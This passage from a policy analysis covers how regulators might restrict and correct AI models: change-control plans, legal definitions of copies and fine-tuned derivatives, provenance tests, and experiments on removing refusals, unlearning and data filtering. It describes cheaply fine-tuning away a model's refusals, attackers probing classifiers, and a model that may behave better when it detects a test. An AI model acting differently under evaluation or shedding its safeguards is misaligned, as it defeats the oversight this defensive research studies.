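The ten-point margin is generous for a tool that initially found 41% of cases. A version that found only 35% might have passed in a large enough test. IMVARIA's plan limits such declines by also requiring every version to meet the original targets of finding more than 30% of patients with the disease and ruling it out in more than 80% of those without it. The study also has a conflict of interest, because IMVARIA's staff helped write it.

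Fibresolve shows that a plan can cover much more than small adjustments. IMVARIA added a new type of network and new kinds of patient data without needing a new application, because the FDA had agreed to the change and the tests in advance.

### Why a general-purpose model is harder to plan for

An X-ray reader has one stated use, and its manufacturer can count its mistakes. A general-purpose model may both write software and answer medical questions. Its developer could promise to keep its coding accuracy above 90%, but keeping that promise would not show whether the next version was better at attacking power grids.

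The FDA has considered what should happen when retraining produces an unplanned ability. In one of its examples, a hospital monitor sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer retrains the software and discovers that it can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new authorisation to advertise this ability.

That rule works for the monitor because staff are unlikely to rely on a prediction the manufacturer doesn't offer. But users of a general-purpose model can find abilities that its developer never advertised. The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws by changing how they asked. Restricting a developer's claims about its model would therefore do little to limit how people use it.

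Testing of medical software also relies on patients not trying to defeat it. If a device does well on 1,000 representative patients, it will probably do about as well on the next 1,000. But an attacker looks for the few harmful requests that a classifier misses and sends more like them. A classifier that blocks 99% of harmful requests in a test may block a much smaller share of those sent by a determined attacker.

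Some manufacturers build medical devices on general-purpose models from other companies. If the supplier retrains its model, the device may change even if its manufacturer does nothing. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes an FDA discussion paper from August that raises the possibility of monitoring the underlying model as well as the manufacturer's own. The discussion paper also suggests assessing such devices somewhat as medical schools assess doctors, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. It requests comments and does not set policy.

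### Limits on dangerous abilities

A plan for a general-purpose model could set limits on dangerous abilities and require the developer to test for those abilities after each change, rather than list every change. The developer could retrain the model freely as long as the test results stayed within the limits. If a version exceeded a limit, the developer would have to keep it off the market until an outside authority had reviewed it.

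OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra can illustrate how this might work. With standard access, the model completed 2.4% of the test tasks that called for a demonstration exploit. A plan might set the limit at 5%. OpenAI could then replace a classifier that was blocking too many harmless requests without seeking approval, provided the completion rate stayed below 5%. If the rate rose to 12%, the change would need approval. The limit would bind OpenAI until the authority agreed to change it, unlike the capability thresholds in the company's own framework.

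This approach suits dangers that people already know how to measure. It would not have caught the flattery in GPT-4o, because nobody had included a test for it. A model may also behave better when it detects a test, as Astra may have done. Routine monitoring would still have to cover problems the plan missed.

Tests of dangerous abilities also go out of date faster than tests for misplaced feeding tubes, and OpenAI had to build a new dangerous-ability test for Astra. Under the FDA's approach, a developer would usually need to file a new application to replace a test in the plan. It would be better to let developers add tests or tighten limits immediately, and to require approval only for removing a test or loosening a limit.

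Developers would also need to know which changes require a full retest. Experts might spend weeks testing a new set of weights, and repeating those tests after every classifier adjustment would delay useful repairs. A plan could require full testing after the weights change and a shorter set of test attacks after a classifier changes. It should also cover changes outside the model, such as higher usage limits or access to new tools.

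The FDA can leave most testing to manufacturers because they must keep records and because selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal. AI developers would have to be under similar duties, and outsiders would preferably run some of the tests. Even then, the plan would bind only the developer, not someone who downloaded an open-weight model and fine-tuned it.

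## When a copy, a fine-tuned version or an imitation counts as the restricted model

The law's definition of a restricted model determines whether the restriction also covers other people's copies of it, or new models they have trained on its answers. California legislators, the European Commission and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, have each written a definition for a different purpose. The legislators had to decide which copies a developer must be able to shut down. The European Commission had to decide who is responsible for an altered model, and the FTC had to decide which models a company must destroy.

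### California's "covered model derivatives"

SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, applied to a "covered model", meaning one that took more than 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million of computing to train. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an unofficial archive copy, it also applied to "covered model derivatives":

- an unmodified copy of a covered model
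- a copy that somebody has changed after training, other than by fine-tuning
- a copy that somebody has fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 FLOP, at a cost of over $10 million
- a copy combined with other software

Fine-tuning that used at least 3×10^25 FLOP and cost over $10 million produced a new covered model. Whoever did the fine-tuning became a developer, with all of a developer's duties.

The $10 million condition for derivatives leaves a gap. Read literally, the definition covers an exact copy of a model but not a copy that someone has fine-tuned for $200 to remove its refusals. This may be a drafting mistake, because there is no obvious reason to exclude cheap changes. The law firm Pillsbury left the condition out of its summary and counted any fine-tuned covered model as a derivative. A court could have closed the gap by treating the altered model as a copy "combined with other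 software", since every model needs other software to run, but then the separate rule for fine-tuning would have had no purpose.

Before starting to train a covered model, a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This meant stopping the training, the model and all its derivatives, but only where the developer controlled them. This limit avoids a problem in the Kill Switch Act, which might require a publisher of open weights to switch off copies it cannot reach. It also means a developer could have completed a full shutdown while thousands of downloaded copies kept running.

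The bill would have reached some of those copies through the companies that rent out computing power. If a customer used enough of it to train a covered model, these companies would have had to be able to shut down whatever that customer was training or running. This might have stopped a large company's altered version but not a small company's, since most people who fine-tune a model use far less computing power than that.

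The developer was also responsible for models it could not shut down. It had to test for the risks of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. It could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. For a publisher of open weights, these duties would have mattered much more than the shutdown rule, because they applied while the publisher could still keep the weights private.

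### The EU's one-third rule and the life of a model

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out who is responsible for a modified model. They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's practical test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original.

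The Commission chose a fraction because training computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of data. Training a model with ten times as many weights on the same examples therefore takes about ten times as much computation, so a fixed limit would have penalised people for modifying large models. The Commission admits that few modifications may currently exceed a third.

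A modifier who exceeds the threshold takes on duties for the modification only, such as documenting the new training data. If the original model posed a systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission.

Changes by the original provider follow a different rule. The Commission considers that a model's life cycle begins with the large pre-training run, the long first stage that gives the model its general abilities. Anything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release, belongs to the same life cycle. The law firm Orrick concludes in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) that a provider's later development never creates a new model, because the computing threshold applies only to other companies.

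This makes routine correction easier because engineers can retrain a model without starting a new legal file, although they must keep its documentation up to date and assess its risks continuously.

The Commission wrote the definition to allocate duties, but it would also work for restrictions. If the Commission used its power to withdraw a model, the provider could not avoid the withdrawal by retraining and renaming it. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share their weights, would count as one model. So would GPT-6.1 Astra and anything OpenAI later built on the same base. But even a properly repaired version would still count as the withdrawn model, so the Commission would have to specify what repair would end the withdrawal.

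### Models that the FTC ordered companies to destroy

In 2021 the FTC settled a case against Everalbum, maker of the photo app Ever. According to JOLT Digest, an online publication of Harvard's law and technology journal, the company had obtained users' data deceptively. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 90 days to destroy all "Affected Work Product", defined as "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" biometric information from the app's users. Everalbum also had to swear under penalty of perjury that it had done so. It could keep anything the law required it to preserve, such as evidence in a lawsuit.

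Earlier FTC orders let companies keep their algorithms even when they had to delete the data. Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021) quotes the acting chair, Rebecca Slaughter, who compared the new remedy of destroying algorithms to making a company give up money it had earned by deception. Another commissioner, Rohit Chopra, called it an "important course correction" and contrasted it with settlements in which Google paid $170 million and Facebook paid $5 billion but both kept their algorithms.

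The FTC used almost the same definition in 2022 against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over Kurbo, a weight-management app for children. According to the law-firm newsletter *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), the company had to destroy any models or algorithms it had developed even partly with personal information from children who used Kurbo. The FTC says a federal court approved the order on 3 March 2022.

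These orders punish the way a company built a model, so the FTC did not have to show that the model was dangerous. A company must destroy a model trained on unlawfully obtained data even if it is harmless, and may keep a dangerous model if the data was lawful. Destruction also leaves engineers nothing to repair, whereas the Kill Switch Act requires a company to preserve the weights.

The words "in whole or in part" set no minimum. The order would cover a face-recognition model trained on a million photos even if only one came from an Ever user. Having to destroy a model over so little data may be tolerable if it is small and the company can rebuild it in a few weeks, but it would be far out of proportion for a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Everalbum agreed to the order and gave up its right to challenge it, so the case did not test how far a court would let the FTC go.

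### Rite Aid's five-year ban and monitoring programme

The FTC's order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is better designed for a technology that a company may want to use again. In announcing the case, the FTC alleged that Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters. The system produced thousands of false matches, some with people suspected of offences thousands of miles away. Employees followed customers, searched them or called the police. Rite Aid allegedly had not tested the system's accuracy beforehand and did not track its errors. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

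The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bars Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores, pharmacies or online shops for five years. Rite Aid had 45 days to delete the customer photos and videos it had used in the system, along with "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part therefrom". It also had to identify the outside companies that had received such material, tell them to delete it and demand written confirmation. This can work when a company knows who has its data, but the publisher of an open-weight model usually does not know who has downloaded it.

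The order also requires a monitoring programme for any automated biometric surveillance system that the ban does not cover. The programme would immediately cover a system that recognised customers by voice or gait, and it would cover face recognition once the ban ends. Before using such a system, and at least once a year afterwards, Rite Aid must assess the risks to customers and test the system under realistic conditions, including for differences in error rates between demographic groups. It must also investigate complaints and, at least monthly, remove from its database any image linked to two or more false results.

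Under the order, Rite Aid must stop using a system if the company lacks reliable scientific evidence that the results are likely to be accurate. It must also stop if it has reason to believe that errors could seriously harm customers and it cannot promptly fix the problem. The order therefore contains an exceptional restriction and a process for routine correction, and it sets out how Rite Aid moves from the restriction to routine correction.

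The five-year period is somewhat arbitrary, since nobody knows how accurate face recognition will be by then. The programme makes up for this, because Rite Aid still may not use a bad system after the ban ends. The FTC also restricted Rite Aid's use of face recognition in general, so the company can't avoid the ban by buying a different model from another supplier. A similar order against an AI developer could forbid it to sell help with cyberattacks for a period, whichever of its models provided the help.

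### The same model under each rule

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2×10^26 FLOP and publishes the weights. In case (a), another firm fine-tunes a copy with 10^22 FLOP. In case (b), a firm trains a copy further with 4×10^25 FLOP. In case (c), a firm distils the model by training a smaller one on the original's answers, without using its weights.

Cost also matters under SB 1047. One of the European Commission's worked examples assumes that an H100, a widely used AI chip, runs at half its peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At that rate and an assumed price of $2 an hour per chip, the original training cost about $225 million, the fine-tuning in case (a) about $11,000, and the further training in case (b) about $45 million.

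| | SB 1047, with a line at 3×10^25 FLOP | EU guidelines, with a line at about 6.7×10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Fine-tuned with 10^22 FLOP | Not a new covered model and, read literally, not a derivative | No new provider |
| (b) Trained further with 4×10^25 FLOP | A new covered model, whose maker becomes a developer | No new provider, if the firm can find out or estimate the original computation |
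| (c) Distilled | Not a derivative; covered only if its own training exceeds 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | A new model with its own provider |

Californian and European officials would disagree about case (b) because California's threshold is a fixed amount of computation, equal to 15% of this model's original computation, while the EU's is always a third of the original.

The EU result would change if the firm did not know how much computation the original had used and could not estimate it. The line would then be a third of the Act's threshold for systemic risk, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. The firm would be far above it and would become a provider. A developer that keeps its training figures secret could therefore give its customers legal duties they would not otherwise have. Even a firm with an estimate may be unsure which side of the line it is on when it is close, because the Commission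 accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error.

Neither threshold applies to the combined training of successive firms. If one firm trains a copy with 5×10^25 FLOP and passes it to another that does the same, together they have added half as much training compute as the developer used. Under the one-third rule, neither firm has clearly become a provider. The Commission could still rely on its broader test of whether the change was significant, but it would have to decide which firm made the change.

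Case (c) falls further outside SB 1047, because everything on the bill's list of derivatives is a copy and a distilled model is not. The bill required developers to consider whether somebody could use their model to create another covered model in a way that might cause critical harm, but a distilled model is often much smaller than its parent and would seldom be a covered model. The bill's list of reportable incidents included theft of the weights but did not mention large-scale collection of a model's answers.

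Suppose the distilled model has 100 billion weights and the firm trains it on 2 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. The EU guidelines estimate training computation as six times the product of those numbers, or 1.2×10^24 FLOP. That is enough for the Commission to regard it as a general-purpose model, but well below the 10^25 FLOP at which it presumes a systemic risk. The firm must add the computation it used to generate private training data, including any answers it discarded. It need not add the computation that went into the parent model, which would bring the total to about twenty times the systemic-risk threshold.

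The result may differ if the original developer does the distilling. The guidelines define a model broadly because techniques such as distillation make it hard to say where a model begins and ends. A small version that the developer distils from its own large model could therefore count as the same model, even though a rival's nearly identical version would be a new one.

An FTC-style order sets no computing threshold. If the original developer had used tainted data, the models in cases (a) and (b) would both have been developed partly with that data. Case (c) would depend on the order's wording. The Everalbum order covers models developed "using" the biometric information, but a firm that distils a model uses only that model's answers. The Rite Aid order covers both data and models derived from the photos, which could include the original model's answers and a model trained on those answers.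 But these orders bind only the company that broke the law and people who act together with it, so an unconnected firm that had distilled the model could keep its version.

### Why a cheap change can matter more

In the example, the firm in case (a) used one part in 20,000 of the original computation. That could easily be enough to remove the model's refusals, judging by the experiment in which Lermen and colleagues did this to an older Meta model for under $200. The firm in case (b) might have spent its $45 million teaching the model Norwegian law. Most people would consider the first version more dangerous, but SB 1047 would have regulated only the second as a new model.

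The amount of computation used in training does not show what the training was for. Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing requests takes much less computation than building a new ability usually does, because the dangerous ability is already in the weights. Turning off a safety classifier or connecting the model to hacking tools takes no training computation. SB 1047 covered copies that had been changed without further training, while the EU's one-third test does not count such changes.

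The European Commission has a partial answer. It justifies the one-third rule by saying that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change the systemic risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications and should allow for them in its own risk assessment. A developer can certainly foresee that someone may remove a model's refusals, and can test for this before release. It therefore makes sense to hold the developer responsible for a cheap change that anyone could make.

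But making the developer responsible does not stop people from using the altered copy. If a small firm sells access to an unrestrained version, the authorities need power over that firm, even if the law regards the original developer as the model's only provider. The European Commission's broader test might give them that power, since the loss of all refusals is arguably a significant change in systemic risk. However, the Commission reassures developers in its FAQ on the Act that most fine-tuning will not make them providers, so a firm could fairly complain if the Commission applied the broader test to an $11,000 modification.

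Fine-tuning is easier to deal with when a customer does it to a closed model through the developer's API, because the developer keeps the weights and can delete the altered version. The guidelines suggest that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who made a change, so the law could sensibly treat that version as the developer's model. A shutdown under SB 1047 would have included it.

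### Tests of whether one model descends from another

Enforcers of a rule about copies must be able to recognise them, but somebody who downloads a restricted model, fine-tunes it and sells it under another name has a strong reason to hide where it came from. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care that people could trace harmful actions to the model or derivative responsible.

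An investigator who has the weights of both models can compare them directly. Light fine-tuning changes weights only slightly, whereas models trained separately from random starting values end up with very different weights. But a seller who offers the model only through an API does not have to show anyone the weights, unless a regulator can demand them.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that needs only the models' outputs. The tester sends the same prompts to the suspect model and the supposed parent and counts how often their outputs match. Unrelated models' outputs also match some of the time, so the tester sends the prompts to several of those as well. If the suspect's outputs match the supposed parent's significantly more often than they match those of any of the unrelated models, that is evidence that the suspect was derived from the supposed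 parent.

Suppose the tester uses 1,000 prompts, and the suspect matches the supposed parent on 620 of them and the closest unrelated model on 480. The gap of 14 percentage points is more than six times the usual sampling error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the figures were 500 and 480, the gap would be smaller than the sampling error and could easily be due to chance. The method adjusts for the number of comparisons, because a tester who makes enough of them will find a large gap by luck. The choice of unrelated models also matters. If the suspect and the supposed parent learned from the same unusual data and none of the other models did, they could agree unusually often even if neither descended from the other.

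*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test for copies based on the order of the original model's training data. Every training example leaves a trace in a language model, but later examples weaken the traces of earlier ones. A copy should therefore show stronger traces of examples from late in the original's training. The tester checks whether the suspected copy's behaviour, or just text it has produced, correlates with that order. If the developer shuffled the data at random, any such correlation in an unrelated model would be due to chance, and the tester can calculate how likely it would be.

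This test requires a record of the training order, which the original developer has but outsiders often lack. The developer does not have to plan for the test in advance. Another method does require altering the model before release: the developer trains it to memorise a secret random string, called a canary, and later checks whether a suspect model has memorised it too. A third method compares the suspect model's performance on the original's training data with its performance on a private set of test questions. This fails if the questions leak, because the copier can then train on them.

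A test for copies can miss one, leaving a dangerous model in use, or wrongly flag an unrelated model, in which case an innocent firm may lose its product. Wrong flags become a serious problem when someone searches a large collection. Suppose a hosting site has 10,000 models, 20 of which descend from a restricted one, and a test catches 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would correctly flag 18 models and wrongly flag about 100. The site could use that result to choose models for closer inspection, but it should not delete every flagged model. A positive result would be much stronger evidence against a single firm that investigators already had other reasons to suspect.

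### What these tests miss about distillation

A distilled model has its own weights and may differ from the original in size and architecture, so comparing their weights would not show that one was distilled from the other. Comparing outputs might work better, because the distilled model was trained to answer like the original. But a firm can train on answers from several models, add its own data and continue training until the new model only weakly resembles any one of them.

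The training-order test instead checks whether a suspect's text is statistically independent of the original training run. Strictly speaking, a distilled model is not independent of that run, because it learned from the original's answers, but any trace of the training order in those answers may be too faint to detect. Even if the test found a trace, that result alone would not show whether a firm had copied the weights or trained on the model's text, which it might have collected from public websites without knowing the source. Enforcing a law that covered copies but not imitations would therefore require further evidence.

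The host of a closed model can also find evidence in its own records. It can detect a group of accounts sending millions of systematic requests and cut them off. An accusation of distillation based on these records may be well founded, but proving it would probably require the accused firm's training data, because the host cannot see what the account holders did with the answers.

Restrictions on users can slow the spread of an ability through distillation. A firm can train only on the answers it gets, so if the public version of a model refuses to write exploits, the firm will collect few of them. The distilled model may still learn to program and reason well, and its maker could then use other sources to teach it to write exploits. Withdrawing the original model stops anyone from collecting more answers, but a competitor can still train on those it has saved and may finish its imitation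 months later.

### Defining the restricted model by what it can do

A regulator could avoid having to decide whether one model descends from another by restricting any model that shows dangerous ability on a stated test. In the example, this rule would cover the $11,000 version with its refusals removed, and the distilled model if it could do the same harm. The rule could exempt a copy that someone had made safe.

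The European Commission considered something similar for deciding which models are general-purpose. It concluded that nobody could write a precise list of the abilities such a model must have, so it chose computation, a single number that developers can estimate fairly easily. It calls computation an "imperfect proxy" and is still looking for alternatives that small companies could use. The idea is more practical for restrictions, because a list of dangerous abilities would be shorter than a list of everything a general-purpose model can do.

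Testing would still be expensive, because trials like those OpenAI ran on Astra can last more than a day. If a thorough test cost $50,000, that would be more than four times the cost of the fine-tuning in case (a), and few small firms would pay for one after every change. The result also depends on the tester's skill and effort, while the fact of whether one model is a copy of another does not. Irregular got less out of Astra than OpenAI's own experts did, so two competent testers could disagree about whether the same model is restricted.

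The test must also have a fixed threshold, because a dangerous model does not become safer when a more capable one appears. The AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level to rise over time. A moving threshold may suit a law that concentrates supervision on the leading companies, but it would be a bad basis for a restriction.

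Combining the two definitions would probably work better, and the Act already has a procedure that could be adapted. A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP may submit test results to show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The burden of proof is on the provider, which cannot rely on its safeguards to meet it. A restriction could cover every copy and fine-tuned version of a model, whoever made it and however little they spent, unless the maker showed by testing that the dangerous ability was gone. The firm that spent $45 million training a model on Norwegian law could afford the tests, and someone who had spent $200 could switch to another model.

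Such a presumption would be unfair for distilled models, because their origin is hard to prove. A regulator would have to test them directly when it had a reason, such as a reported attack or a developer's records of outputs being collected in bulk. Some imitations would go undetected for a while, particularly small ones that nobody thought to test.

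## Experiments on whether a removed capability stays removed

If a regulator exempts copies of a restricted model once their makers have removed the dangerous ability, it needs to know how easily somebody could put the ability back. Researchers have tested this by removing a kind of knowledge from a model, training the model further and measuring how much returns. Knowledge that a model had learned and its developer had then suppressed usually came back quickly, but teaching a model something it had never learned took much more work.

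### Four kinds of restriction

A developer that wants a model to help with ordinary biology but not with biological weapons can train it to refuse dangerous requests, or put a safety classifier around it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The developer can also try "unlearning", which means training a finished model further to erase or scramble particular knowledge, or filter the training data so that the model never sees the dangerous material.

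| Restriction | What the developer changes | In a downloaded or stolen copy |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | How the model responds to requests | Present, but cheap further training can remove it |
| Outside classifier | Nothing in the model | Absent |
| Unlearning | How the model handles one subject internally | Present, but further training often undoes it |
| Filtered training data | What the model learns in the first place | Present, and harder to undo |

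All of these restrictions except the classifier stay in place when the weights are copied. But anyone who has the weights can also retrain the model, so the protection depends on how much retraining each restriction survives.

### Removing the refusals from gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that they first trained away the model's refusals. Afterward it refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology, with a web browser, and separately in cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but unable to build such a model from scratch.

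One test asked for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version beat the expert score of about 20%. A regulator who tested only the released version would have learned almost nothing about what the weights could do.

OpenAI compared the altered model with o3, a closed model it had placed below the High threshold in its safety framework. In OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the rest. In tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored on average about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

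The cybersecurity training achieved little. The altered model still failed every simulated network attack unless it received hints. The training had no refusals to remove in these tests, and the model mostly failed for general reasons, such as mismanaging its time or giving up too early. A developer who fixed those habits to make the model a better programming assistant might therefore also make it better at hacking.

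According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field. That was a reasonable basis for releasing the model, but the finding covers only one model in 2025, and a better-equipped attacker might have got more out of it. OpenAI also took into account that other open-weight models already came close to gpt-oss on most biology tests. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain those other models in the same way, so they probably understated what those models could do. They also warn that several releases could each add only a little risk but together reach a dangerous level.

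### Models that behave alike but relearn at different speeds

A developer might hope to improve on refusals by making the model behave as if it had never learned the subject. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, using small models of 100 million weights. One had learned English and Korean, and another only English. They trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model on text in both languages until the two gave nearly identical outputs. They also trained a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the English-only model in the same way.

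All three models now appeared equally poor at Korean. But when Lee, Foote and colleagues trained them on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the new model and the English-only one, which learned at about the same speed. The same thing happened with models that had learned to multiply and divide and then imitated a model that could only add and subtract.

A model that has lost an ability can give the same answers as one that is hiding it, which is a serious problem for anyone who certifies a model by asking it questions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, reports the view that safety fine-tuning often adds a "wrapper" around existing abilities without removing them.

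The experiment also suggests a remedy. Distillation can help a competitor get round a restriction, but it can also make a restriction last, because a new model trained on an unlearned model's answers picks up its behaviour without its hidden knowledge. Training a new model is expensive, so Lee, Foote and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

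Here α sets how much of the old model to discard, and β sets the strength of the noise. If α is 0, nothing changes, and if both are 1, training starts again from random weights. A higher α made the knowledge harder to restore, but the repair took more computation. At the strongest setting, the treated model resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and producing it took 60–80% as much computation. The developer needed to label only 0.01% of the training data.

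The results were less impressive on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion weights. The researchers measured weapons-related knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. The method slowed relearning, but the model's general-knowledge score fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee, Foote and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much data as the original training. They may be right, but they did not test a longer repair.

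### Never teaching the dangerous material

*Deep Ignorance*, by Kyle O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), reports the largest published test of filtering from the start of training. (A different O'Brien co-wrote *Deployment Corrections*.) The team trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch on 550 billion tokens, one on all the data and the others on data without documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, which removed about 8% of the documents. A milder version used a small language model to restore harmless documents to the data for the final stage of training.

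Researchers compared filtering training data with "circuit breaking", a form of unlearning that scrambles a model's internal activity when it reads dangerous text. Before any retraining, the two methods worked about equally well, and neither did much harm to general knowledge. The researchers then trained the models on text about biological threats, as an attacker might. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier methods had withstood.

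Running 10,000 steps is inexpensive. Each attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed $3 an hour per chip. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They expect good training material to be the greater obstacle, since the WMDP data and tests cost over $200,000 to produce. That cost would deter most amateurs but probably not a government.

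Their models were also weak by the standards of 2025. The researchers stopped once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the biology questions. Always picking the longest answer would have scored 46%, so they also used stricter subsets of the questions. Even so, a multiple-choice test measures factual knowledge and provides little evidence of whether a model could guide somebody through laboratory work.

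Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, address part of the question about size. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They hid individual tokens rather than dropping whole documents, so that a model could still learn from the rest of a page. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When they dropped whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. The model that never saw the medical tokens scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

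Filtering also worked better on larger models within that range. An attacker needed 13 times as much text to bring the largest filtered model back to normal on medical text as to do the same for a model treated with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), a leading unlearning method. But larger models needed less retraining relative to their original training, whichever method the researchers used. A filter that protects a small model may therefore not protect a very large one for as long.

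Partially filtering a subject out of training data may have no effect on what a model can do. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of biology in some of gpt-oss's training data, and Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which had no such reduction. The two models did about equally well in biology. They differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the filter's effect, but it is a good reason to ask a developer for test results as well as a description of the filter.

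### Putting dangerous knowledge where the developer can delete it

Filtering depends on finding nearly all the dangerous text. Developers can instead train on everything but confine the dangerous subject to a part of the network that they later delete. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes an early version of this method, tested on a model with 700 million weights. During training, words related to virology changed only a reserved part of some layers. After the researchers deleted that part and retrained the model on virology, its prediction error was still 0.182 higher on text related to biological weapons and 0.032 higher on general text.

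Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and used it to remove knowledge of biology from a model of 254 million weights that they had trained on Wikipedia. They then retrained the model on biology until it matched a model that had never lost that knowledge. This took 350 steps, compared with 50 after RMU and 325 to 350 after data filtering. Their method therefore resisted retraining about as well as filtering did, and it added about 5% to the computation used in the original training.

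The method's advantage is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. Another experiment tested removing Spanish from a bilingual model when a fifth of the Spanish text was unlabelled. The model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from about one million. Once the reserved part of the model has begun to specialise in Spanish, most of the unlabelled text changes that part too.

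*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a model with several removable modules, each for a different subject. The host switches on the modules that a user is allowed to use. One such model nearly matched five separate models that the researchers had trained on filtered data.

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, went further by starting from finished models, including ones with 26 and 35 billion weights. These models contain many small networks called experts, and a router chooses a few for each token. The researchers added eight new experts to each layer, trained the model to send dangerous material through them, and then deleted those experts. They used a light form of RMU to clean up what remained.

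They then fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, without the life-science material. The table gives the scores on WMDP's biology questions, with RMU alone for comparison.

| Model | Original score | RMU, before and after fine-tuning | Removable experts, before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 83.2% | 44.1%, then 78.3% | 32.4%, then 42.8% |
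| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 37.4%, then 82.0% | 29.6%, then 55.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 78.9% | 29.2%, then 60.8% | 33.6%, then 41.3% |

These models are much larger and newer than those in the earlier experiments, but the comparison favours the new method because Jin and colleagues kept the extra experts attached during fine-tuning and removed them afterwards. Much of the dangerous knowledge that returned therefore went into the part they were about to delete. Somebody who downloads the public version does not have those experts, so any new knowledge must go into the remaining weights. The experiment supports using the method when a developer retrains its own model, but it does not show how the released model would withstand an attacker. Even under these favourable conditions, Intern-S2 regained nearly half of what it had lost.

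The deleted experts also need guarding. When the researchers put them back into the cleaned Qwen model, its score rose from 32.4% to 80.8%. Someone who stole only those experts could add them back to the public version with the same effect.

### How routine work restores a capability

Jin and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned Qwen and Intern models to follow instructions better, as a developer might. This undid most of the unlearning, even though the training wasn't meant to restore dangerous knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues also found that circuit breaking quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia articles, but the filtered models' scores on biological threats did not change.

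A regulator might order a developer to remove some biological knowledge from a hosted model, and the developer might use unlearning to do it. If its engineers retrain the model a month later because it flatters users, as GPT-4o did, the knowledge may return without anyone intending it. Tests for flattery would not reveal this, so the engineers would have to check for the knowledge after every such update and perhaps repeat the unlearning.

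A developer can also restore an ability without changing the weights. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers and gave their models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models then answered well. Circuit breaking made it harder for a model to use the abstract, so it complemented filtering. None of the defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

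The researchers add that a model offers limited extra help if the user can find the same text with a search engine. This is convincing for a single fact in a single paper, but less so for a very capable model, which might combine dozens of papers and explain why an experiment had failed. As models get better at reasoning from what they read, missing knowledge will probably restrict them less.

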